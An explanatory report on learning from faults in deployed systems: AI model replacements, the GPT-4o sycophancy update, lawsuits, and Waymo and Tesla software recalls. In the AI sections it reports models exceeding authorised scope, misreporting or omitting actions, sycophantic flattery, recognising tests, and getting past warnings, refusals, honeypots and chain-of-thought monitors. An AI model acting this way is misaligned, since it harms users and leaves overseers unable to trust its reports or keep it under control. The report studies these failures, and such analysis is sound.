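The table also makes airliners look worse than they are, because it averages over time rather than over flights. Airlines buy a new type gradually, so few people fly on it while it is most dangerous. If the fleet grows steadily from zero over the 20 years, the average flight faces only 1.2 times the floor. The A320's first crashes came while the fleet was small. A chatbot provider that switches all its users to a new model at once gives up this protection.

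### What carries over from one model to the next

Some of what a company learns about safety carries over to its next model. A newly trained model may behave differently from its predecessor in ways nobody planned, but the company keeps its tests, training methods and records of past failures. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* described the safety measures for GPT-5.2 as largely the same as those for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

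For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI re-ran jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, that had worked in earlier testing. It built other tests from difficult conversations with real users and from answers that users had marked as false. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it took some of the hardest hacking exercises from the benchmark involved and added a honeypot, a planted shortcut that a well-behaved model should leave alone. The card compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on these and other tests:

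| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Tried to get round a refusal by an automated reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Attacked the honeypot | 55.4% | 0% |
| Obeyed improper instructions on a planted message board | 52% | 0% |
| Caused harm such as a data leak in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, with instructions on when to ask permission | 8.0% | 3.0% |

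These are large improvements, and OpenAI could not have trained Astra on two of the tests, those on warnings and the automated reviewer, because it wrote them after training had finished. The last row is a better guide to what customers experience, because the instructions on asking permission are the default. With those instructions, the gap between the models shrinks from more than fivefold to less than threefold. The instructions gave Astra no measurable benefit on data leaks, where the rate was 4.3% without them and 4.5% with them.

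Tests built from an old model's failures also favour its replacement. Suppose two models each fail in 5% of conversations, independently of each other. On a test made only of conversations in which the old model failed, the old model will fail 100% of the time and the new one about 5%, though neither is safer overall. The test would also miss every failure unique to the new model. OpenAI acknowledges part of this problem. It expected older models to do poorly on its fixed set of jailbreaks because attackers had designed the prompts to beat those models.

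Other results got worse. Companies monitor models partly by reading the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what appears there, and could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to sabotage a task. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company takes this trend seriously and has extended automatic monitoring to all outside use in which Astra operates tools. When models become harder to monitor, every other fault can take longer to detect and learn from, which means a higher τ in the simple model.

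Regressions appeared in 2025 as well. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, published that April, reported that o3 made false claims in 33% of its answers to questions about public figures and o4-mini in 48%, compared with 16% for the older o1. OpenAI explained that o3 made more claims overall, which led to more correct claims as well as more false ones.

Risk also depends on how much harm each failure does, and a more capable model can do more damage when it fails. In its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, summarised in *Section 4a*, Anthropic called the model its best aligned by a significant margin and also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. Both can be true, because expected harm doubles if failures become five times rarer but each does ten times as much harm.

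### GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026 OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October, because its safety results had slipped. Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* that people expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. OpenAI confirmed the cancellation on 28 September. The model "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

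*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one measuring whether it stayed within what the user had authorised and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, quoted in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026), the model pressed on without asking permission, sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe, and was not always honest about which actions it had taken.

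The model had also become less lazy, however. Jain told the newspaper that OpenAI had to find "the right line between staying within scope, but also avoiding laziness". Training that rewards a model for persisting when it meets an obstacle may also teach it to get past obstacles that someone put there on purpose. If so, the same change made the model more useful and caused the regression, and a fix that simply discouraged persistence would make the model lazy again.

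The learning loop succeeded in this case because OpenAI found the fault before any customer had used the model. Boeing, by contrast, learned of the 737 MAX's fatal fault only after airlines were carrying passengers on it. The cancellation also kept GPT-6 Astra in service longer than planned, which gave OpenAI more time to learn about a model already in use.

But the company chose the tests, set the passing standard and decided that the model had failed. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the halt and called for independent oversight of such choices. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem may leave the underlying fault in place, so OpenAI would need evidence of improvement in other situations. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University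 of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but said the published information didn't establish how likely the model was to hurt anyone.

Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out 50 days after the cancellation. According to OpenAI's own summary of the results, discussed by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. It was less resistant to jailbreaks at first, and OpenAI adjusted the model's refusals of high-risk requests to compensate.

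Leaving out an obstacle resembles one of the faults that stopped GPT-6.1, dishonesty about what the model had done, though nothing establishes that the two have the same cause. OpenAI evidently judged the newer problem small enough to accept. Mowshowitz thinks equal scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because models that recognise tests inflate the results more each time. The suspicion is reasonable but hard to quantify, because outsiders have no good way to correct the scores for how behaviour changes when the model thinks nobody is testing it.

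### When only part of the learning carries over

The simple model can allow for partial carry-over. Let *c* be the share of learning that survives a replacement. The new model then inherits that share of its predecessor's progress and starts afresh on the rest. After many replacements the average hazard settles at

*average ÷ floor = 1 + 9(τ/T)(1 − q)(1 − c)/(1 − cq), where q = e^(−T/τ)*

With *c* at zero, this is the earlier formula. For a model replaced every six months it gives:

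| Share of learning that survives | τ = 2 years | τ = 18 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.96 | 1.90 |
| 50% | 7.52 | 1.45 |
| 90% | 3.66 | 1.09 |
| 97% | 1.98 | 1.03 |

Carrying over some lessons from one model to the next is helpful but not essential when learning is fast, but keeping half of them barely helps when learning is slow, because companies retire each model before they have learned much from it and then lose half of that. To match the airliner's 1.9, a company that takes two years to learn and replaces its model every six months must preserve just over 97% of what it learns. If it replaces its model every 75 days, it must preserve about 99%.

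Tests can preserve lessons well only from failures that someone has recognised and turned into a test. A known jailbreak, for example, is easy to rerun on every new model. Slow harms are the least likely to have a test, so lessons about them are probably the least likely to carry over to new models, even though they most need to.

A lower floor can make up for some of this, as it did with jets. GPT-6 Astra's rate of harmful outcomes in the simulated office work was about a fifth of GPT-5.6 Sol's when neither had the instructions on asking permission. If a new generation's floor were a fifth of the old one's and all learning started again every 75 days, users would face an average rate of 0.6 times the old floor for faults with an 18-day learning time. For faults with a two-year learning time, the average would be 1.9 times the old floor, so users would have been safer keeping a fully debugged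 version of the old model.

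## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it had put into ChatGPT in May 2024. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them when it should not have. OpenAI recognised the problem within three days and had reversed the update about two days later. GPT-4o may also have had faults that take months to appear. Plaintiffs have since blamed it for suicides and delusions that they say developed over months of conversation, but the courts have not yet ruled on these claims.

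### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI gave a day-by-day account in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which it published on 2 May.

| 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began the rollout |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the rollout |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | Monitored early use, internal signals and user feedback, and concluded by Sunday that the model was misbehaving |
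| Late on Sunday night | Changed the system prompt |
| Monday 28 April | Began a full rollback to the previous version of GPT-4o |
| About 24 hours later | Completed the rollback |

The system prompt is a set of instructions that a company places before every conversation. Changing it takes no retraining, so OpenAI could reduce much of the harm on Sunday night while it prepared the rollback. The rollback took a day because engineers had to keep the service stable, so even a server-side fix is not instant at this scale.

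OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the same week, reported that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. If each sent about 26 messages a week, the average later in 2025, they sent 1.8 billion a day, or roughly 7 billion over the four days or so the update was in use. That is an upper limit on exposure, since some messages went to other models, and most answers were probably harmless.

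OpenAI took longer to notice the fault than to remove it. It still had the previous version, so it could restore that before looking for the cause. The explanation it published on 2 May was still an "early assessment".

### How changes that looked good combined badly

OpenAI makes updates like this one by post-training, which adjusts the behaviour of a model that has already learned from a vast amount of text. OpenAI first trains the model on examples of ideal answers, written by people or by other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, reward signals score the answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. The weight OpenAI gives each signal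 affects how the resulting model behaves.

The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It had also seen cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that this was widespread.

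OpenAI has not published the weights it gave each training signal, but an invented example shows how two changes that are harmless separately can do damage together. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan. The main signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while signals that reflect users' approval score the candid answer 0.6 and the flattering one 0.9. Training favours the answer with the higher total, which here is the flattering one, by 1.5 to 1.4.

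| Weight on main signal | Weight on approval | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| 40% | 60% | 0.68 | 0.78 |

If engineers make only one of two changes that each shift 30% of the weight to approval, the candid answer still scores higher than the flattering one. If they make both, the flattering answer scores higher. Testing each change separately would not reveal this, but OpenAI also tested the combined model before launch, so it had a chance to catch the problem.

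### The checks before launch

OpenAI's offline tests run a new model through fixed sets of questions covering maths, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness. The updated model generally did well. The tests were not broad or deep enough to detect sycophancy, even though the Model Spec explicitly discourages it and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time.

The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also tested the model's answers in high-stakes situations, such as questions about suicide or health. A sycophantic model could pass both kinds of test and still tell someone in a manic episode that giving away their savings was a brilliant idea. Some OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance on the company's models, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. OpenAI also tested for deception and false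 claims, but used those tests more to track progress than to block launches.

The staff who talk to each new model before launch came closest to finding the fault. Some worried about the change in tone and style, and some reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy.

Finally, OpenAI ran a small A/B test, giving some users the new version and comparing their reactions with those of users who still had the old one. The test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two side-by-side answers people preferred, and how much they used the product. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it.

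But the model's fault was being too eager to please, which itself helped it score well on this test. The test also relied on some of the same thumbs ratings that had helped to cause the problem in training. Including more users would only have measured their approval more precisely. A canary release, in which a company first gives a new version to a small share of users, catches a fault only if it affects something the company measures. OpenAI could have learned more from the same trial by having people read a sample of the conversations and count how often the model endorsed a bad idea.

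OpenAI then had good numbers but uneasy testers, and it chose to launch. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post named after OpenAI's own, called this the biggest mistake. The criticism is fair, but easier to make in hindsight. Experienced testers probably feel vaguely uneasy about many updates that turn out to be fine, and a company that stopped every time would release very little. The testers' doubts would have been more useful if OpenAI had delayed the launch long enough to find out what was causing them.

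### An unannounced change

OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the changes to be fairly subtle, and its release notes did not describe them in enough detail. Users who noticed the flattery had to work out for themselves that the model had changed. Others could easily have mistaken the flattery for a considered opinion. If the chatbot praised a plan it had criticized a few days earlier, they might have attributed the difference to the plan instead of the update.

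OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in ChatGPT during the model's first year, all under the same name. Anyone investigating a harmful conversation therefore needs to know when it took place as well as the model's name, and has to rely on OpenAI to identify the version.

In its two accounts, OpenAI promised to:

- treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and false claims as reasons to block a launch, even if the A/B results look good and the evidence of a problem is hard to quantify;
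- add tests for sycophancy to the launch process, and improve its other offline and A/B tests;
- give more weight to the judgement of people who try the model by hand;
- let volunteers try some updates early, in an "alpha" phase;
- announce changes to ChatGPT's models, however subtle, and explain their known limitations;
- give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction when it trains on their feedback;
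- give users more control over the model's personality.

Seventeen months later, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra for exceeding its authority and misreporting its actions, which suggests that the company kept its first promise. The promise to announce updates is harder to check, because outsiders cannot easily tell an unannounced update from no update.

Training for long-term satisfaction should discourage praise that people enjoy at first but later regret. It may not reduce dependence, because someone who relies on a chatbot for company could be satisfied with it for years.

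### Lawsuits over suicides and delusions

On 26 August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death by suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, that April. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) called it the first suit of its kind against the company. The parents allege that ChatGPT became Adam's suicide coach and isolated him from people who loved him.

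OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company told the court that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about recurring suicidal thoughts dating from years before he first used it. Both sides can be right about what the transcripts contain, because a chatbot can repeatedly recommend a helpline and still make things worse in the rest of the conversation.

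Adam Raine died before OpenAI released the April update. Lawdragon (2026), a legal publication, notes that the rollback came less than three weeks after his death. His parents' complaint is therefore about earlier versions of GPT-4o, and the rollback returned all users to an earlier version.

Seven more suits followed in November 2025, according to *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (Batt and Dinçer, 2025). Batt and Dinçer work for one of the organisations that brought the suits. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the Superior Court of California grouped 12 cases together and paused them until a trial judge could take over (*Order Re*, 2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) gives details of the eight cases covered by the plaintiffs' original request, with a warning that the request is a partisan document. Five of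 the eight concern deaths, of people aged between 16 and 48.

Plaintiffs have filed more suits since OpenAI retired GPT-4o. In June 2026 a Canadian mother alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged her daughter to kill herself (*Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, The Straits Times, 2026). A man with bipolar disorder claims that the chatbot encouraged his manic thinking (Carroll, *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt*, 2026). By late July OpenAI faced about two dozen such suits, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50. Swift thought the litigation could last for years (*OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026).

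State governments have sued OpenAI too, Florida in June 2026 and eight more states on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful. The states also cite the sycophancy of some of its models as evidence that it set out to manipulate users and make them dependent. OpenAI describes the sycophancy of the April update as an accident, which contradicts the claim of intent for at least one week. But training a model on users' approval could encourage dependence even if nobody intended it.

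The rulings so far have dealt with procedure. In April 2026, for example, a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The ruling allows the case to proceed but does not establish that ChatGPT played any part in the deaths. If OpenAI settles the suits, courts may never determine what caused the deaths.

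The number of lawsuits also can't show how much harm GPT-4o did. The world's average suicide rate is roughly 9 deaths per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, about 45,000 of 500 million users would die by suicide in a year even if ChatGPT had no effect. If ChatGPT raised or lowered the risk by 5%, there would be about 2,250 more or fewer deaths. A few dozen lawsuits are compatible with either outcome. Lawsuits reflect only the harm, because people whom a chatbot talked out of suicide have no reason to sue.

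### Withdrawal, return and retirement

OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5, but restored it for paying subscribers after users protested. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes some users as genuinely attached to the model, which it says was known for its people-pleasing style. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had wanted more time to move work such as generating creative ideas to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth.

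OpenAI could not judge from the strength of the protests whether bringing the model back was safe. Many people were no doubt complaining, reasonably, about losing a tool that suited them, but people who had become dependent on the model would have protested too. OpenAI had faced much the same problem in April, when users' approval of the update did not show whether it was good for them.

The reaction also showed that removing a model can itself harm users. In April users lost a version that had been in place for a few days. By August some had been talking to GPT-4o for more than a year, and a person who confides in a chatbot every night may be badly upset when it disappears. OpenAI could limit that harm by giving notice, as it did the second time, but during the notice period people would keep using a model that might be harming some of them.

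OpenAI announced GPT-4o's final retirement on 29 January 2026 and removed it from ordinary ChatGPT conversations on 13 February. By then OpenAI had added warmer conversational styles to its newer models, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That could be more than 800,000 people, if the percentage refers to ChatGPT's weekly users. The percentage also understates the model's popularity, because most users did not pay for ChatGPT and so could not choose GPT-4o. Business customers could use the model in their own customised chatbots until 3 April, and OpenAI kept it available to developers, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

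### Faults in one answer and harm over months

The fault in the April update was visible in a single answer. A tester could describe an obviously bad plan and see from the reply that something was wrong, without knowing anything about the user. The update also reached everyone within two days, so many people could compare the new ChatGPT with the one they had used earlier that week. Rapid deployment sped up learning in this case, and OpenAI thanked the users who had spoken up.

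Some harms alleged since then would also be visible in a single conversation. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had drawn up a schedule for tapering her off the medication that was keeping her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). A neurologist could tell from the transcript whether such a schedule was dangerous, and OpenAI could turn the case into a test for its next model.

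Other alleged harms are much harder to find this way. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents several plaintiffs, alleges that 15-year-old Mathias Habib killed himself after three months of philosophical conversations in which ChatGPT convinced him that life was suffering. It also alleges that two other people developed psychosis over several months of use. If these accounts are accurate, a reviewer might have read almost any single message without concern. The earlier plaintiffs also blame features such as memory, human-like warmth and round-the-clock availability, all of which can be helpful on any given day.

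Half a billion people using the update for four days adds up to about 5.5 million years of use, far more than most drug trials accumulate, but nobody used it for longer than four days. To look for slower harms, OpenAI could follow volunteers for six months or more and randomly assign some to a less flattering or less available version. It could then compare how isolated or distressed the groups had become.

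Such a trial would outlast most of OpenAI's current models. GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for 21 months, and the Raines filed their suit 15 months after its launch. If models are replaced sooner, a person who comes to harm over six months may have talked to three of them. It would be hard to establish which one was responsible or whether the newest still has the fault.

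## Waymo's software recalls, 2025 to 2026

Faults in driverless taxis are easier to trace to a particular version of the software. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, owns all its cars, knows which software each one runs, and must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. It can send a repair to every car within two weeks. Even so, its cars kept passing stopped school buses and entering closed freeway lanes after it installed fixes for both faults.

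### Recalls without a garage visit

Under US law, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must tell NHTSA and repair the vehicles free of charge. Traditionally, the manufacturer writes to the owners, who book a repair. Some never see the letter, and others put off the repair or sell the car. NHTSA estimated in 2015 that about a quarter of recalled vehicles go unrepaired.

An over-the-air update, a software change sent by network to vehicles already in use, makes the visit unnecessary. The law still calls the repair a recall. A company that can repair its cars overnight may file the recall after it has finished, as Waymo did in two of these four cases:

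| Recall filed | Fault | Vehicles | State of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2025 | Driving on while a school bus still showed its stop signals | 3,067 | On every car by 17 November 2025 |
| 17 June 2026 | Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | On every car by 29 June 2026 |
| 19 November 2026 | Driving in closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | In development, with cars kept off freeways |
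| 19 November 2026 | Responding wrongly to police directing traffic | 4,488 | Completed on 6 November 2026 |

The first two rows come from Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The November recalls covered 4,488 vehicles, the figure given in both *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) and *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026). The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report that put the number at 3,871, but that is the figure from June, when Waymo recalled only fifth-generation cars that could use freeways without a driver. The November recalls also included sixth-generation cars.

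The school-bus fix took 12 days to reach every car, and the June freeway fix took 13. If a quarter of the cars in the school-bus recall had not been repaired, about 770 would still have had the fault. Waymo could probably have fixed the school-bus fault faster, but it tested the fix first and then installed it in stages, much like a canary release.

Speed is the easiest thing to measure about a fix. How well it works becomes clear only in later driving, and outsiders can judge that only with evidence that doesn't depend entirely on the company.

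### How the school-bus fault arose

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children. The bus signals this with flashing red lights and a stop arm, a sign that swings out from its side. Waymo's cars would slow or stop as they should, but some then drove on before the bus had finished.

Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public and school buses. This caused no such trouble until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. A car waiting for a school bus could now determine that it was blocking the bus and drive on. As with the GPT-4o update, a change that probably looked like an improvement had interacted badly with part of the existing design.

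Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on while the stop arm was still out. In October, engineers investigated why cars were passing school buses more often and found the cause. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after a media report about a Waymo in Atlanta. On 30 October, a company safety committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next routine release. Waymo began installing it on 5 November and finished on 17 November, 56 days after the first known case.

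NHTSA estimated that Waymo's cars were driving about 2 million miles a week, according to TTNews' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. At that rate, they could have covered up to 16 million miles in those 56 days. Installation took only 12 of the days, while 38 passed before the committee acted. Spotting the pattern in September could have saved weeks, whereas a faster network would have saved little time.

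Waymo reported no collisions from the fault and 12 citations, or traffic tickets, all between 25 September and 14 November.

### Austin's request to stop at school hours

The school district in Austin, Texas, recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars in autumn 2025. In one, a Waymo drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district's lawyer, Jennifer Bergeron Oliaro, wrote that five of the violations came after Waymo had assured the district, in a letter of 5 November, that software updates were in place. She concluded that the updates were "clearly not working as intended".

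Those five cases are weak evidence that the fix failed, because Waymo had only begun installing it on 5 November and some or all of the cars may still have had the old software. They do show that Waymo reassured the district too early.

The district asked Waymo to stop driving while buses were picking up and dropping off children until it could ensure its cars would obey the law. On 24 November the head of NHTSA's defects office wrote to ask Waymo whether it had stopped driving at those times or planned to, whether it had a fix, and whether it would file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused to suspend service, but its safety board decided on the recall eight days after the inquiry.

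Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports Waymo's reasons, which were that it thought the November update was sufficient and that its cars now behaved better around school buses than human drivers do. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, added that Waymo has 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers.

The argument has some force. If Waymos do hit fewer pedestrians, withdrawing them at eight in the morning would put some of their passengers into more dangerous cars just as children are walking to school. But a good overall record is weak evidence about one particular mistake, and Waymo was relying on a fix that had been on every car for less than three weeks. A suspension would also have kept the company from learning whether the fix worked. Waymo could have avoided both problems, at some expense, by putting a safety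 driver in each car near schools for a few weeks.

### The wrong answer on 12 January

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo passed a school bus in Austin after a person gave it bad information. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account, based partly on video. The bus had stopped at about 7.55 am with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The Waymo, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop.

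The car then sent a question to remote assistance, the staff who advise Waymo's cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four before the Waymo and one behind it, and nobody crashed. Two days later, another reported incident in Austin involved a bus on a special-needs route.

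The recalled fault doesn't seem to explain what happened on 12 January, because the car waited for an answer, and even a perfect repair of the August software would not have corrected the agent. Waymo could train its agents better, show them clearer pictures, or program a car to stay put when its own cameras contradict the answer. It can update the cars over the air, but each agent has to learn separately, much as pilots do. Remote assistance can also become a bottleneck, as it did during a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, when cars sent in more questions than staff could answer promptly.

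The five other vehicles support Waymo's point that people often pass school buses illegally. They don't show that Waymo's cars do better, because that would require knowing how often human drivers and Waymo's cars each encounter a stopped bus and wait.

### NHTSA's recall query

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, to examine whether the school-bus recall had fixed the defect. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA will also examine what caused the incidents. The query can lead to a demand for another recall, but opening it does not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed.

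NHTSA has not published the number of incidents. It marked both the total and the number reported by Waymo as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the regulator's document. Without those numbers, it is hard to judge how well the fix worked from the fact that most of the incidents NHTSA counted came after it.

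Suppose there were 100 incidents, 40 of them in the nine weeks between the arrival of the faulty software and the end of the repair, and 60 afterwards. What happened to the weekly rate depends on how long the 60 took:

| Period after the fix | Incidents per week before | Incidents per week after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 school weeks, to November 2026 | 4.4 | 1.7 | Down about 60% |
| 9 school weeks, to early 2026 | 4.4 | 6.7 | Up 50% |

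The fix helped somewhat in the first case, probably more than the table shows if Waymo was running more cars by then, and did nothing useful in the second. Both cases are consistent with the statement that most incidents came after the repair.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had "received no citations since March". That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a car gets a citation only if someone records the violation and acts on it. The reply also suggests that citations continued into 2026, well after the company had told a school district the problem was under control.

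### Construction zones and closed freeway lanes

Waymo has been quicker to withdraw its cars from freeways than from streets with school buses. On 11 April 2026, a Waymo in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into a planned construction zone. Five more did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars get information about closures and respond to them.

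On 18 May, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active construction lanes. The company took its cars off freeways the next day. The Miami Herald reported that the pause affected San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami, and quoted Waymo describing such pauses as "proactive decisions". Waymo had no fix ready for the freeway fault but believed it had already installed one for the fault in Austin. That may explain why it accepted a pause on freeways but refused one in Austin.

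Waymo said its cars had entered construction zones because they failed to recognise them or gave too much weight to avoiding another hazard. The June update addressed both problems and made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one. Cars began returning to freeways on 25 June.

Waymo's cars had eight more closed-lane incidents on freeways between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. In one of the eight, on 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day, a Waymo tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic on another freeway and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

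California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues the state's permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from freeways starting 11 November, calling its driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department acted because cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective actions and restrictions, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). The ban covers both driverless testing and the commercial service (MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026) and lasts until Waymo corrects the problems (KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*).

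Waymo responded that the Burlingame incident had caused no injuries or collisions and that it was working with the state to resume freeway driving. It also stopped driving on freeways in every other market, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a final fix.

### Whether the November recall repeats the June one

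Both recalls concern the same kind of dangerous event. In June, Waymo recalled cars that could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. In November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), it recalled cars that in unusual circumstances could enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving. The November description is somewhat broader, since a lane can be closed without construction. But the closed lanes near Burlingame did contain construction, and the June fix was meant to keep cars out of such places.

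It is less clear whether the same software fault caused both, because Waymo hasn't publicly explained the November incidents in as much detail as the school bus incidents. The June fix may have failed in some situations, a later release may have undone part of it, or cars may have entered the lanes for a new reason. These possibilities call for different repairs, but the danger to road workers is the same in each case.

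Waymo listed 13 incidents in just over five weeks in the spring and 11 in just under six weeks in the autumn. These counts show little sign of improvement, but they aren't directly comparable, because the company restricted freeway driving for part of the spring and may have driven many more freeway miles in the autumn. If it did, the number of incidents per mile could have fallen a good deal.

Keeping cars off freeways is a crude remedy, but like grounding a type of airliner, it works even if nobody understands the fault. Waymo can impose such a limit on the whole fleet at once, and it did something similar after trouble with flooded roads earlier in 2026. NHTSA recorded that by 20 April every affected car had new maps and tighter limits on driving in bad weather, while the final remedy was still in development. The disadvantage is that Waymo can't learn whether its cars have become safe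 on freeways while they stay off them, so it will have to find out from simulation, test tracks or cars with safety drivers before it asks California to lift the ban.

### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Tesla had the same difficulty on a much larger scale. In December 2023 it recalled just over 2 million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States, because Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, did too little to keep drivers paying attention. An over-the-air update made the warnings more prominent and added checks on drivers using the system.

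In April 2024 NHTSA closed a long investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, having found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers appeared to play a part. It immediately opened a recall query into whether Tesla's update was good enough, citing crashes of updated cars and its own preliminary tests. It also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. Tesla had sent out the update in days or weeks, but the query was still open in autumn 2025, about 18 months after it began.

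Waymo owns its cars, so unlike Tesla it doesn't have to persuade private owners to accept an update. The maker of an open-weight AI model has even less control than Tesla, because it can't send an update at all. But Waymo's ownership also makes its repairs harder for outsiders to check. Anyone can buy a Tesla and test it before and after an update, while a regulator that wants to do the same with a Waymo car needs the company's help.

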